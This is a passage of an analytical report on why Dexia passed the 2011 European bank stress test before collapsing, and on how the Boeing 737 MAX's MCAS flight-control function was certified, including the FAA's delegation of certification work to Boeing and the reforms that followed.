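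Belgium paid €4bn for the group's Belgian bank. Dexia (2011) estimated that the sale would cause a loss of about €3.8bn but reduce the group's short-term funding need by more than €14bn. The group also lost its main source of deposits. The Belgian bank had been lending to the French arm, Dexia Crédit Local, and handled much of the group's borrowing from the European Central Bank.

The governments did not let the remainder go bankrupt, because its swap partners included the ten largest international banks and its failure would have triggered the state guarantees immediately. The Commission first approved a smaller, temporary guarantee of €45bn. The permanent one, agreed at the end of 2012, was for €85bn. By then Dexia also needed capital, and in November 2012 France put in €2.59bn and Belgium €2.92bn. The Global Treasurer's *Dexia Wins Further Government Capital Injection of €5.5bn* (2012)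 counted this as the third bailout in four years. Dexia has been winding down since. According to its *Annual report 2015*, its balance sheet shrank by €183bn in four years.

The Cour des comptes estimates that Dexia cost French public bodies €6.6bn between 2008 and 2012, after deducting €0.9bn of guarantee fees, and says Belgium's cost was at least as large. The French total covers more than the 2011 collapse, since it includes €2.7bn of shares bought in the 2008 rescue and €2.2bn for older holdings that became worthless. It also includes €2.6bn spent on new capital in 2012, but the auditors could not yet say how much of that would be recovered.

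### Had the markets simply changed?

On 5 October, as Dexia was being broken up, a European Commission spokesperson defended the stress test, arguing that Dexia's pass did not reflect badly on it because government debt markets had deteriorated since July. Michel Barnier, the commissioner responsible for banking rules, added that the problem was now more about liquidity than solvency, according to Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011). A speaker in the finance committee of France's Assemblée nationale similarly blamed the markets' "unreasonable" belief that governments might not pay.

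This is partly true. The test used figures from December 2010, so it could not account for events in August 2011. Long-term rates fell after the Greek plan of 21 July, six days after the results were published, and nobody could have predicted the date of the October withdrawals.

But on the day it published the results, the EBA described a danger close to what later happened to Dexia. It warned that a worsening government debt crisis could cause "funding pressure (in terms of both cost and availability)", and it was particularly concerned about banks that relied on short-term market borrowing in foreign currencies, such as dollars. It also said that the effects outside its calculation, including difficulty in raising funds, might be more significant than the direct losses on government bonds.

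The warning did not lead to action on Dexia because the EBA tied its follow-up to the capital ratio. It asked supervisors to make banks that failed the test raise capital, and to press banks that were "close to 5%" and had large holdings of troubled government debt. Dexia had such holdings, but its capital ratio was 10.4%, well above 5%. A reader of the report would have learned that some banks lacked secure funding, but would have found Dexia among the strongest.

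Supervisors had measured Dexia's funding weakness before the bank passed the stress test in July 2011. French rules required a bank to hold liquid assets worth more than everything it had to pay within a month. Dexia Crédit Local had fallen below that level in June 2010 and was below it again in May 2011, and the supervisor made allowances for it. The later market turmoil therefore explains why Dexia collapsed in October much better than it explains why the bank passed in July.

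Barnier's distinction between liquidity and solvency is also a little too simple. Dexia's common equity before deductions fell from €17.1bn at the end of 2010 to €9.9bn at the end of September 2011, according to the European Banking Authority's *Composition of capital as of 30 September 2011 (CRD3 rules)*, although some of the fall probably reflects losses on the break-up itself. Later that autumn, the EBA had banks value their government bonds at market prices and meet a 9% threshold. The National Bank of Belgium's *Capital buffer exercise 2011* (2011) reports that Dexia was €6.3bn short. Most of that could come from the higher threshold, since raising it from July's 5% to 9% required another €5.6bn on Dexia's €140.8bn of risk-weighted assets. The shortfall therefore suggests that lenders had some reason to doubt the 12.1%, but it does not show that Dexia would have failed July's 5% threshold.

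The test's purpose may have made all this harder to see. Its assumptions "are intended to restore confidence in the resilience of the banks tested", according to the National Bank of Belgium's *KBC Bank and Dexia Capital Update* (2011). A supervisor with that aim has less reason to publish how many weeks a bank could last without new borrowing, since the figure might start a run.

### Liquidity rules after Dexia

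The EU was already drafting liquidity rules when Dexia failed. Barnier pointed to two requirements in the proposed law. The first, which became the liquidity coverage ratio, would make banks hold enough high-quality liquid assets from 2015 to get through a month of crisis. The second, the net stable funding ratio, limits how much a bank can use short-term borrowing to fund long-term assets. Dexia's business was based on that kind of funding.

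Both address the right weakness, but Dexia's history is a reason for caution about the first. Its French arm already had a one-month requirement and broke it, and the supervisor did not force a solution. Enforcing the rule might have pushed the bank into the crisis that everyone hoped to avoid. A month's reserve is also short against a drain that lasted from spring to October. It would have given the governments valuable time to plan a break-up but would not have replaced the lost lenders.

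The European stress test is still a test of capital. The 2025 exercise holds each bank's balance sheet fixed, under the assumption that lenders renew their loans and depositors stay. A bank could therefore finish the test with a high capital ratio even if its swap partners were about to ask for more cash than it could raise. Any warning would have to come from the liquidity figures that its supervisor collects separately.

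## How was the 737 MAX certified with a dangerous flight-control function?

Dexia's lenders left after the bank had passed its test, but the fault that brought down two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft was already in the design when the FAA, the US aviation regulator, approved it on 8 March 2017. The fault was in the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without any command from the pilots.

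Two inquiries reconstructed how MCAS, the flight-control function, was certified. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blamed both Boeing and the FAA. The committee's Democratic staff spent 18 months on the report and worked from about 600,000 pages of records. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), an international team that the FAA set up, produced *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Its members came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, and they spent two weeks studying Boeing's certification documents.

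### Why Boeing added MCAS

In 2011 Airbus was offering a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft in response, so it decided to put larger, more efficient engines on the 737. The 737 dates from the 1960s, when passengers often boarded by stairs, and it sits low. The engines on the previous generation, the 737 NG, hung only 17 inches (43 cm) above the ground, so Boeing had to mount the new ones further forward and higher up.

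This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. On the MAX, engine thrust at a high angle tended to push the nose up further. The control column's resistance also slackened as pilots pulled it back in a high-speed wind-up turn, a tightening turn that manufacturers must fly for certification. The FAA requires a smooth response. Boeing considered small metal vanes on the wings, but they did not solve the problem, so it turned to software.

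MCAS began as a way to meet a certification rule. It worked by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots push or pull the column to move the elevator, a hinged surface on the stabiliser. The angle of the stabiliser itself sets the trim, the balance around which pilots make these movements. When a sensor near the nose showed a high angle of attack, MCAS turned the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second to bring the nose down.

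Every MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS read only one on each flight and switched to the other on the next. If the sensor in use wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down even though the aircraft's path was normal. The pilots could trim the nose back up, but MCAS could repeatedly push it down again until they disabled it.

Boeing had already built a more cautious version of MCAS for the KC-46, a refuelling tanker it makes for the US Air Force. According to the House committee, the tanker's version took readings from at least two sensors and could move the stabiliser only once per activation, with limited power. A pilot could also stop it by pulling back on the column. The MAX had none of these protections when it was certified.

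### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

The first version of MCAS for the MAX could move the stabiliser only slightly, by at most 0.6 degrees. It acted only if both the angle of attack and the G-force (the load a hard manoeuvre puts on the aircraft) were high, and airline pilots rarely fly like that. The G-force condition also protected against a faulty sensor, because a false angle reading in a steady climb would have met only one condition.

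Test pilots then found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. On 30 March 2016, the MAX programme's leaders approved a redesign that let MCAS act at low speed and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. The redesign extended MCAS to what the JATR calls "the low-speed and 1g environment" (1g is the load of ordinary steady flight), so a single false reading could now trigger it during a normal climb.

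The higher limit also made the pilots' reaction time much more important. At 0.27 degrees per second, the stabiliser would reach the old limit of 0.6 degrees in just over two seconds, so a single activation would have much the same effect whether a pilot responded after four seconds or ten. Under the new limit, the stabiliser would move 1.1 degrees in four seconds and the full 2.5 degrees in a little over nine.

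### What Boeing told the FAA

Boeing says it told the FAA and foreign regulators "on numerous occasions" that it had expanded MCAS to work at low speeds. It also says FAA staff observed the expanded version during certification flights. The presentation for the March 2016 redesign included a plan for FAA pilots to try the expanded version in a simulator that June and in flight that July. The House committee accepts that some communications with the FAA mentioned the new speed range.

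The JATR found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe MCAS's extension to low speeds. It concluded that the FAA's technical staff would not have learned key details from the documents, such as which signals MCAS used and how far it could move the stabiliser. Many of the documents were revisions of ones for the 737 NG, and the description of MCAS was scattered across several of them.

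Both accounts can be true. Some FAA staff saw the stronger version of MCAS in flight, while the engineers who relied on the paperwork had a description of the weaker version. Even watching MCAS work as intended would not have shown anyone how it would respond to a false reading.

In 2013 a group of Boeing employees worried that stressing that MCAS was new could have a "greater certification and training impact", so they decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing 737 function that also moves the stabiliser automatically. That description was technically correct, and Boeing points out that its staff repeatedly mentioned MCAS to the FAA by name and called it new. But the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA gave MCAS little attention because Boeing presented it as a modification of Speed Trim for limited conditions.

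The MAX's certification involved 88 issue papers, which record how a manufacturer and the FAA settle difficult questions about a design. None was specifically about MCAS. The JATR thought an issue paper on MCAS would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator. When that happens, a pilot cannot raise the nose even by pulling the column all the way back.

### Why one sensor was allowed

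In a safety assessment, engineers list the ways a system can fail, classify each failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and then work out how rare it has to be. The FAA defines a catastrophic failure as one likely to kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft. In a circular on smaller aircraft that the House committee quotes, the FAA wrote that no catastrophic failure should result from a single broken component. A hazardous failure can be acceptable if its probability is low enough.

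Boeing classed the loss of MCAS as minor, which permitted a probability of one in 1,000. It classed the more dangerous failure, MCAS activating when it should not, as hazardous, which required a probability of no more than one in 10 million per flight hour but did not require a second sensor. Had Boeing classed that failure as catastrophic, it would have had to show that no single fault could cause it, and a design that read one sensor could hardly have met that standard.

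Boeing reached one in 10 million by multiplying two probabilities. It set the chance that the aircraft would be in the less usual part of its flight range at one in 1,000. The system itself then had to fail no more than once in 10,000 hours:

1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000.

The JATR objected that the one-in-1,000 figure came from a method for choosing which handling tests to fly, and that engineers do not normally use it to calculate failure rates. More basically, multiplying by one in 1,000 assumes that the fault does serious harm only in those rare conditions, but a sensor that wrongly shows a high angle can set off MCAS in ordinary flight shortly after take-off, when both accidents happened.

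A rough calculation shows how much this allowance mattered. CNN found at least 216 reports since 2004 of angle-of-attack sensors that failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment. The FAA handles about 16.1 million flights a year, according to the *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) on the agency's aircraft certification process. Over 15 years, that is about one report per million flights. Many faults probably go unreported, and only some make the sensor read too high. If the true rate were ten times higher, a single sensor would still easily meet a limit of one in 10,000, but it would miss a limit of one in 10 million by a wide margin, even allowing for flights that last several hours.

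In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor or whether "some checking" took place, but Boeing kept the system dependent on one sensor.

### Four seconds to respond

The hazardous classification depended on how the pilots would respond. Boeing assumed that they would recognise an unwanted MCAS activation as a runaway stabiliser, a known fault in which the trim motor keeps running. Pilots learn to stop it with two cutout switches between the seats. Boeing expected them to respond correctly within four seconds, taking one to notice the fault and three to react. By then the stabiliser would have moved about 1.1 degrees, which Boeing considered manageable.

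The four seconds come from FAA guidance on how long test pilots should wait before correcting a fault they are deliberately testing. The JATR observed that manufacturers seem to have treated this wait as a prediction of how quickly an airline pilot would respond to a surprise, and it could find no study to support the number. The three-second part dates from decades ago, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. A NASA study of working airline pilots found that they took considerably longer than the guidance allows, even when they expected the event. The FAA shares the blame because it asked manufacturers to justify a recognition time only if it was shorter than one second.

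Boeing had its own evidence against the assumption. In an email of 1 November 2012, an engineer described recent simulator sessions in which the stabiliser ran away during a wind-up turn. One test pilot, with help from a colleague, responded in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds to use the cutout switch and found the outcome catastrophic. The engineer asked whether training and knowledge of MCAS would make pilots respond fast enough for the failure to be rated hazardous, or whether Boeing should "step up to catastrophic" because some pilots would not recognise the failure in time.

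Boeing kept the "hazardous" rating. In six versions of an internal document issued between 2015 and 2018, it gave four seconds as the typical reaction time and said that a crew that took more than ten could not stop the aircraft from going too fast. Boeing told the House committee that it had no record of sharing any version with the FAA.

Two pilots are far too few to show how often airline crews would respond slowly. But test pilots who know that a fault is coming should react faster than most, so one slow response was a good reason to run more sessions with ordinary airline pilots. The session took place more than three years before the 2016 redesign, and the wording about reaction times barely changed afterwards. Boeing had tested the runaway only in wind-up turns, the situation for which it originally wanted MCAS.

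### The alarms that Boeing did not simulate

In the simulator, the pilots had to deal only with a moving stabiliser, but the failure of a real angle-of-attack sensor causes other problems at the same time. On the Lion Air flight that crashed, the false reading set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and produced wrong airspeed and altitude displays. MCAS activated after the crew retracted the flaps. The crew then had to decide which problem to tackle first, and a runaway stabiliser was not the obvious choice.

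The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in September 2019 that Boeing had considered MCAS acting without a command but had not evaluated all the alerts that could accompany it. Boeing's safety assessment and simulator tests did not examine how MCAS and the alerts together would affect which procedure pilots chose, according to the passages the House committee quotes.

Boeing's engineers discussed these other warnings but drew the wrong conclusion. In June 2016 a test pilot found that MCAS kept undoing his attempts to trim the aircraft. When an engineer asked what would happen with a faulty sensor, a colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS "shuts down immediately". Another wrote that he did not consider the problem a safety issue, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and end up badly out of trim. Participants in a review meeting on 22 June then decided that other systems, such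 as the stick shaker, would also be reacting to a failed sensor and that MCAS was "small in comparison". They saw no need for a redesign, although the other warnings should have led them to expect pilots to respond more slowly.

Boeing told the committee that its engineers and pilots had considered repeated activation, which later occurred in the accidents, and had judged that a crew could manage it with well-understood techniques.

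On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. MCAS had activated more than 20 times in response to a false reading. It had also activated on the aircraft's previous flight, and that crew landed safely, so Boeing was right that recovery was possible. But Boeing had assumed that pilots would recover reliably, and the NTSB found that none of the crews on the three flights it studied responded as Boeing had assumed.

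The third of those flights was Ethiopian Airlines 302, which crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. By then the FAA had ordered an addition to the flight manual on handling a runaway stabiliser, and Boeing had sent airlines a message explaining MCAS. A false reading again triggered MCAS, and the crew lost control. This second accident suggests that lack of information was not the pilots' only problem.

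According to the JATR, even the correct procedure could fail, because pilots who have cut power to the trim motor have to bring the stabiliser back with a hand wheel. The wheel gets harder to turn the faster the aircraft is flying and the further it is out of trim. A crew that spends too long working out the problem may therefore lack the strength to carry out the procedure.

### An amendment to a certificate from 1967

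Boeing applied to amend the 737's type certificate, which the FAA first issued in 1967, instead of applying for a new one. The FAA reviewed what Boeing had changed and whatever those changes affected, and it did not need to review the rest again. This saves a great deal of work on parts with a long service record.

The angle-of-attack sensors fell outside the review because Boeing had not changed them since the 737 NG and MCAS did not affect how they worked. But MCAS relied on the sensors, so a fault that used to produce false warnings could now also make MCAS push the nose down. The JATR recommended that the FAA also review "areas affecting a change."

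The amendment also allowed Boeing to meet some newer rules only in part. One of these requires a manufacturer to show that crews can safely use each piece of cockpit equipment, individually and in combination with the others. Boeing did not identify MCAS as covered by the rule, so nobody designed tests of how pilots would cope with it. The official summary of the certificate nevertheless listed the rule without exception.

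The JATR found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the existing procedure for amending a certificate, and that FAA staff had no doubt the MAX qualified. The Special Committee, which the US transportation secretary appointed, defended the decision more strongly. It asked a wide range of aviation experts whether a new certificate would have brought closer scrutiny or a safer aircraft, and they consistently said no.

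The people the committee interviewed included FAA and Boeing staff who had worked on the certification and had reason to defend it, but their answer is plausible. Under a new certificate, the FAA would have examined the sensors again, probably found that they met their own standard, and could still have missed what MCAS did with a bad reading. The committee wanted the FAA to consider more fully how a changed item interacts with the rest of the aircraft. The JATR agreed, although the two reviews differ in tone.

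### Why pilots did not know about MCAS

Boeing wanted 737 NG pilots to need no more than FAA Level B training to fly the MAX. This training can consist of lectures or a computer course and does not require a flight simulator. Boeing aimed to keep it to 16 hours or less. Simulator sessions would have taken time, cost the airlines money and made the MAX harder to sell.

On 30 March 2016, about three hours after the programme's leaders approved the stronger MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, emailed the FAA to ask for permission to remove MCAS from the crew operations manual and the training material. Boeing told the FAA that MCAS operated "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope", which described the old version much better than the new one. The FAA official who approved the removal did not know about the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether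 Forkner knew about it when he sent the email.

The deletion also weakened the review by the FAA board that decides what training pilots need for a new model. According to the JATR, the board was not fully aware of MCAS because it was no longer in the draft manual, so the board could not properly judge whether pilots should train for it.

Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time, defended the omission in 2019 by arguing that a manual should contain what pilots need to fly the aircraft, not every detail of its systems. The principle is sensible, since a crew in an emergency has no use for a long technical description, but Boeing had rated the failure in internal documents as hazardous "with pilot training to recognize the runaway". Pilots already trained for a runaway stabiliser, but the Indonesian accident investigators noted that a crew unaware of MCAS might mistake it for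 Speed Trim, which moves the stabiliser in normal operation. John Hamilton, a senior Boeing engineer, told Congress in October 2019 that pilots did want more information and that Boeing would add it to the manuals.

Boeing planned a cockpit light for MCAS but later decided to use the existing Speed Trim warning light instead. The MCAS light would have come on only when the system failed to act, so it would not have warned the crew in either crash. But every MAX pilot would have learned from it that MCAS existed.

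### Testing, analysis and disclosure

Leaving out the alarms was the most serious testing error, but not the only one. To check how the MAX handled when out of trim, Boeing moved the stabiliser for three seconds at 0.2 degrees per second, the speed of the pilots' electric trim, for a total of 0.6 degrees. MCAS moves the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so it would have moved it 0.8 degrees in the same time. The JATR also found that Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce the force needed to turn the hand wheel, so a pilot could recover in the simulator with an effort that would not have been enough in flight.

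The analysis probably did more damage, because Boeing used it to decide which tests it needed. If it is safe to assume that pilots will respond within four seconds, there is little reason to test confused crews in a simulator. The JATR also found that, after the redesign, Boeing had not adequately reviewed its assumptions, consistently updated its safety assessments or identified the extra workload that the stronger MCAS could cause for a crew. Engineers could have corrected all of this with what they already knew about the aircraft.

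Boeing's incomplete disclosure made the problem harder for outsiders to notice. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard analysis, while the important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal documents. The JATR concluded that even the summary arrived too late to influence the design. An FAA engineer who had read about the ten-second response could have challenged the "hazardous" classification. But full disclosure would not have revealed how crews would cope with a real sensor failure, because Boeing had never simulated one with all its alarms. The House committee notes that no specific rule required Boeing to report the slow response. It could not say whether the omissions about MCAS were deliberate deception or poor judgement.

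After the Lion Air crash, the FAA reviewed how it had certified MCAS. In a draft report it never finalised, the agency identified gaps in the information Boeing had provided but no breach of the rules. Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. The House committee took two crashes of a compliant aircraft in less than five months as proof that the regulations themselves needed repair. Christopher Hart, who chaired the JATR, made a similar but milder point, writing that as systems become more complex, compliance with every rule "does not necessarily ensure safety". Boeing has since redesigned MCAS to use both sensors.

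## Was delegating certification to Boeing the cause?

By the time the FAA approved the 737 MAX, Boeing employees were doing most of the certification work for the agency. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that the FAA had delegated too much, which weakened its oversight and made the public less safe. Others who examined the certification found the system sound, or put more weight on what Boeing had withheld from the FAA.

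### How delegation works

US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified people outside the agency, and the FAA has done so for more than 50 years. It used to rely largely on individual engineers, some of them consultants and others employees of manufacturers. The FAA appointed these engineers itself, and each had a regular contact at the agency. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which it authorises a company and the company selects the employees who will act for the FAA. Boeing's ODA unit had about 1,500 of these representatives, whom Boeing appointed, paid and supervised.

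The FAA still issues the type certificate, is ultimately responsible for the design's safety, and decides which parts of a project to delegate. It was meant to hand over well-understood, low-risk work and keep anything new or safety-critical.

Delegation exists because the FAA has limited staff and a manufacturer's engineers know the product better than outsiders. Aviation authorities in other countries delegate too. In 2018, four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. According to the JATR, the FAA's office for overseeing Boeing had 24 engineers, six of them senior. That is about one engineer for every 60 Boeing representatives.

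The FAA and Boeing divided the MAX project into certification plans. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 plans (32%) to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%). These counts come from a timeline by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2020). The delegated plans included those for the flight controls and stabiliser, which covered MCAS, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

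The Special Committee to review the Federal Aviation Administration's Aircraft Certification Process gives a slightly different starting point, 35 of 93 plans. It explains that the delegated share changed as the FAA's confidence in the design and in Boeing evolved. That is reasonable for a five-year project, but Boeing made MCAS much more powerful in March 2016, so the FAA had reason to review that part again before delegating it.

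### The conflict of interest

A representative who withholds approval may delay an aircraft that their own employer wants to sell. In a November 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived potential "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The House committee, which got the survey from a whistleblower, also says the 39% "experienced" undue pressure, which is a stronger claim. Two senior managers of the MAX programme told the committee that they knew of the survey but did not consider undue pressure a significant issue.

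The FAA already had reason to worry about Boeing. In a settlement that took effect in January 2016, Boeing paid $12m to resolve 13 enforcement cases and investigations, most of them about its failure to fix or prevent known problems. The FAA also required the two most senior people in Boeing's ODA programme not to advocate for the company. In November 2018 the FAA opened a formal action against Boeing over undue pressure on its representatives.

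The committee's best evidence is that representatives knew of problems and did not pass them on. Several knew about the test pilot who took more than ten seconds to respond in the simulator. Another had questioned whether pilots could counteract repeated MCAS activation. In 2017 a representative knew that an alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors did not work on most MAX aircraft. The type certificate required this alert, but Boeing kept delivering aircraft without telling the FAA or the airlines.

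Representatives had no duty to report such concerns, and Boeing's procedures let them contact the FAA only on narrow technical questions, leaving the rest to managers and advisers. An engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that under the old one, "we knew we'd lose our livelihood" if they didn't decide as the FAA would. That threat may have been weaker than he remembered, since the FAA once took more than three years to drop an engineer whose work it had concerns about.

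### The case for the existing system

The Special Committee found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the certification process and that the FAA had chosen appropriately what to review itself. The committee called delegation "an appropriate and effective tool" and warned that radical changes could destroy the collaboration and expertise that safety depends on. It pointed to the fatality rate of US airlines, which fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in 1996 to 0.6 in 2019. The FAA relied on delegation throughout that period. If the agency had to make every finding itself, its engineers would have less time for the riskiest ones.

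The airline figures are weaker evidence than they look. They cover only US carriers, so they leave out all 346 deaths on the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines flights. Many of the aircraft US airlines flew in 2019 were also designs the FAA had approved before any company had an ODA.

The Special Committee describes its approach as "collaborative, not investigatory". It could establish that people had followed the process, but that does not show whether the process was good enough. In a February 2021 audit, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General agreed that Boeing and the FAA had followed the process, but found that weaknesses in it had led to "a significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. It also found that Boeing's ODA did not ensure that representatives were adequately independent. Even the Special Committee wanted the FAA to address undue pressure and clarify when representatives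 could speak directly to FAA specialists.

### What Boeing concealed

In January 2021 Boeing reached an agreement with the US Justice Department over a charge of conspiracy to defraud the United States. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides what training pilots need, by hiding that MCAS could now operate at low speeds. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5bn, most of it to airlines, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charge later if Boeing kept to the terms.

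Concealment would mislead any reviewer, whether Boeing or the FAA employed them. Boeing had not submitted certification documents on the stronger MCAS, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). The FAA's engineers would therefore have been working from an outdated description even if the agency had delegated nothing.

But the deception in the criminal case concerned pilot training, so it does not explain why Boeing let MCAS depend on one sensor or why the company underestimated the danger of a false reading. The prosecutors also said that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior managers had not facilitated it. In March 2022 a jury acquitted Mark Forkner, one of the two pilots, of fraud.

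The criminal case against Boeing never reached trial. In 2024 the Justice Department said Boeing had broken the agreement. The two sides then negotiated a guilty plea, which a judge rejected. Boeing and the department made a new agreement in 2025, and the judge dismissed the charge that November. DeFazio and Larsen (2022), the congressmen who had led the House investigation, thought the FAA was slow to consider civil penalties against Boeing or the people responsible.

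### What FAA staff reviewed and missed

If delegation was the main cause, FAA staff should have done better on the work they didn't delegate, and they kept the review of MCAS for years. The Special Committee says both that the FAA retained approval of the flight controls "through the end" of certification and that it delegated that approval after several years of review. These statements are hard to reconcile, but either way the FAA had a long time to examine MCAS.

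The FAA's test pilots knew about the redesign because it affected their flights. They did not tell the office overseeing Boeing or the group responsible for pilot training, and both learned of it only after the Lion Air crash. Boeing should have informed those offices, but the FAA also had nobody in charge of the whole certification who could have combined what each office knew. The FAA itself decided to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the four-second reaction time was based on its own guidance.

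The ODA may still have been part of the cause. Boeing's representatives knew about the slow response in the simulator, but their FAA counterparts did not. An FAA employee with the same information would have had less to lose by reporting it.

### When managers overruled their engineers

In some disputes, FAA engineers had the information, objected to a design and lost. One dispute was about the cable that controls the MAX's rudder. An engine that breaks apart can throw fragments that cut through nearby controls, as happened on a DC-10 that crashed in Iowa in 1989, killing 112 people. In 1997 the FAA warned Boeing that putting new engines on the 737 would mean reexamining this risk.

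In 2016 FAA managers offered Boeing a way to show that the MAX met the rule without changing the design. At least six specialists refused to agree, and an expert panel supported them. In all, at least 18 FAA officials, 13 of them technical experts, recommended against accepting the design. The responsible manager replied that the FAA had followed all its rules and procedures, and the design did not change.

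The second dispute was about lightning protection on the Boeing 787. Much of the aircraft is carbon fibre, which conducts electricity poorly, so Boeing put copper foil on part of the wing to keep a strike from igniting the fuel. It later decided that the foil was unnecessary and built about 40 sets of wings without it before the FAA had approved the change. The FAA's Boeing office rejected the change on 22 February 2019. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers reversed the decision a week later. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the House committee that manufacturers may build what they like at their own financial risk but may not deliver it without approval.

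The managers may have been right about the engineering, and somebody has to settle such disputes. Neither the cable nor the foil played any part in the MAX crashes. But delegation and concealment cannot explain the managers' decisions, because FAA engineers had done the review and understood what they were objecting to. The committee thinks the cause was regulatory capture, meaning that the regulator had come to serve the industry it oversees.

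An FAA staff survey offers some support for the committee's view, with 56% of respondents in the aircraft certification service saying they believed outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. But only a quarter of the FAA's aviation safety staff took part, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to respond. If the committee is right, taking work back from Boeing would remove one source of pressure but leave another.

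### The record of other delegated designs

The 787's batteries are the closest parallel to MCAS. Because lithium batteries can catch fire, the FAA set nine special conditions for installing them in 2007. One of its engineers proposed enclosing them in a steel container. According to a former FAA engineer, managers did not support the proposal and left the decision to Boeing's ODA, which found that the batteries met the conditions without an enclosure. In January 2013, batteries on two 787s failed, producing fire and smoke, and the FAA grounded the fleet. Boeing then had to put the batteries in a vented metal container, similar to the one first proposed.

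The NTSB found that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the worst effects of a battery fire and that the FAA had failed to notice. This is good evidence that delegation can produce a false pass, but the FAA again shares the blame.

The grounding of two aircraft types does not show how often delegated certification fails. Between 2013 and 2017, the FAA issued 4,173 supplemental type certificates, which approve modifications to existing designs. A fair test would compare how often delegated findings and the FAA's own findings, matched for difficulty, later proved wrong. The FAA's checks were a poor source of data for this comparison, because the inspector general found in 2015 that they often identified minor problems such as paperwork errors.

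The MAX's return to service is another, imperfect test of whether delegation was the cause. According to HSToday, the FAA made the findings on the design changes itself rather than delegating them to Boeing. Yet the Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure. Boeing therefore did not need delegated authority to influence the result.

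On this evidence, delegation made the faults in MCAS harder to discover but did not create them. Boeing's engineers made the errors, and the Boeing employees best placed to tell the FAA about them had little reason or opportunity to do so. Boeing's concealment better explains why pilots lacked training than why the design was approved. The Special Committee is probably right that the FAA cannot do without delegation, but that does not justify how the FAA delegated the MAX's certification.

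### One approval for many countries

Countries that import aircraft rarely repeat the whole certification. Under agreements with the United States, they validate the FAA's certificate by examining selected points, such as new features or differences between their rules and US rules, and accepting the FAA's findings on the rest. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approved the MAX within weeks of the FAA. Repeating the work in every country would be expensive and take up the time of scarce experts.

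The drawback of regulators accepting one another's findings is that several approvals may rest on one examination. Suppose that each of five regulators has a 60% chance of catching a fault. If they work independently, the chance that all five miss it is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. If four of them accept the first one's finding, the chance of missing it is 40%, even though the aircraft has five certificates.

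Some foreign authorities based their own training requirements on FAA reports meant only for US operators, according to the Special Committee. The deception of one FAA group could therefore affect pilots whom the FAA did not regulate.

After the second crash, other regulators grounded the MAX without waiting for the FAA. China did so on 11 March 2019 and EASA on 12 March, a day before the FAA. EASA then reviewed the redesigned aircraft itself and cleared it in January 2021, two months after the FAA.

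### The reforms

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over it. The FAA must now approve each person a company selects for its ODA unit and assign its own staff to advise them. Managers who interfere with these representatives' work can face fines. Before delegating a critical design feature, the FAA must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond.

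Manufacturers must also disclose the possible failures of any system that can operate critical flight controls without a command from the crew. MCAS is such a system, and this requirement would have made it much harder to leave the redesign out of the certification documents.

The law required an expert panel to examine safety culture and delegation at Boeing and similar companies. Its February 2024 report contained 27 findings and 53 recommendations. The panel found that Boeing had reorganised its ODA unit, which reduced opportunities to interfere with representatives, but that managers could still retaliate against them, particularly through salaries and the order of layoffs. It also found a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other employees on safety culture.

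### The door plug, and what Boeing may do again

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Boeing had delivered the aircraft about two months earlier, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2024). The NTSB found that four bolts were missing because workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for a repair and not put them back. The approved design included the bolts, so this was a manufacturing failure rather than another design flaw that certification had missed.

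The Alaska accident still bears on delegation, because since 2019 the FAA rather than Boeing had issued the airworthiness certificate for each MAX. The FAA had therefore given the Alaska aircraft its final approval, and taking that task away from Boeing had not been enough to catch the missing bolts.

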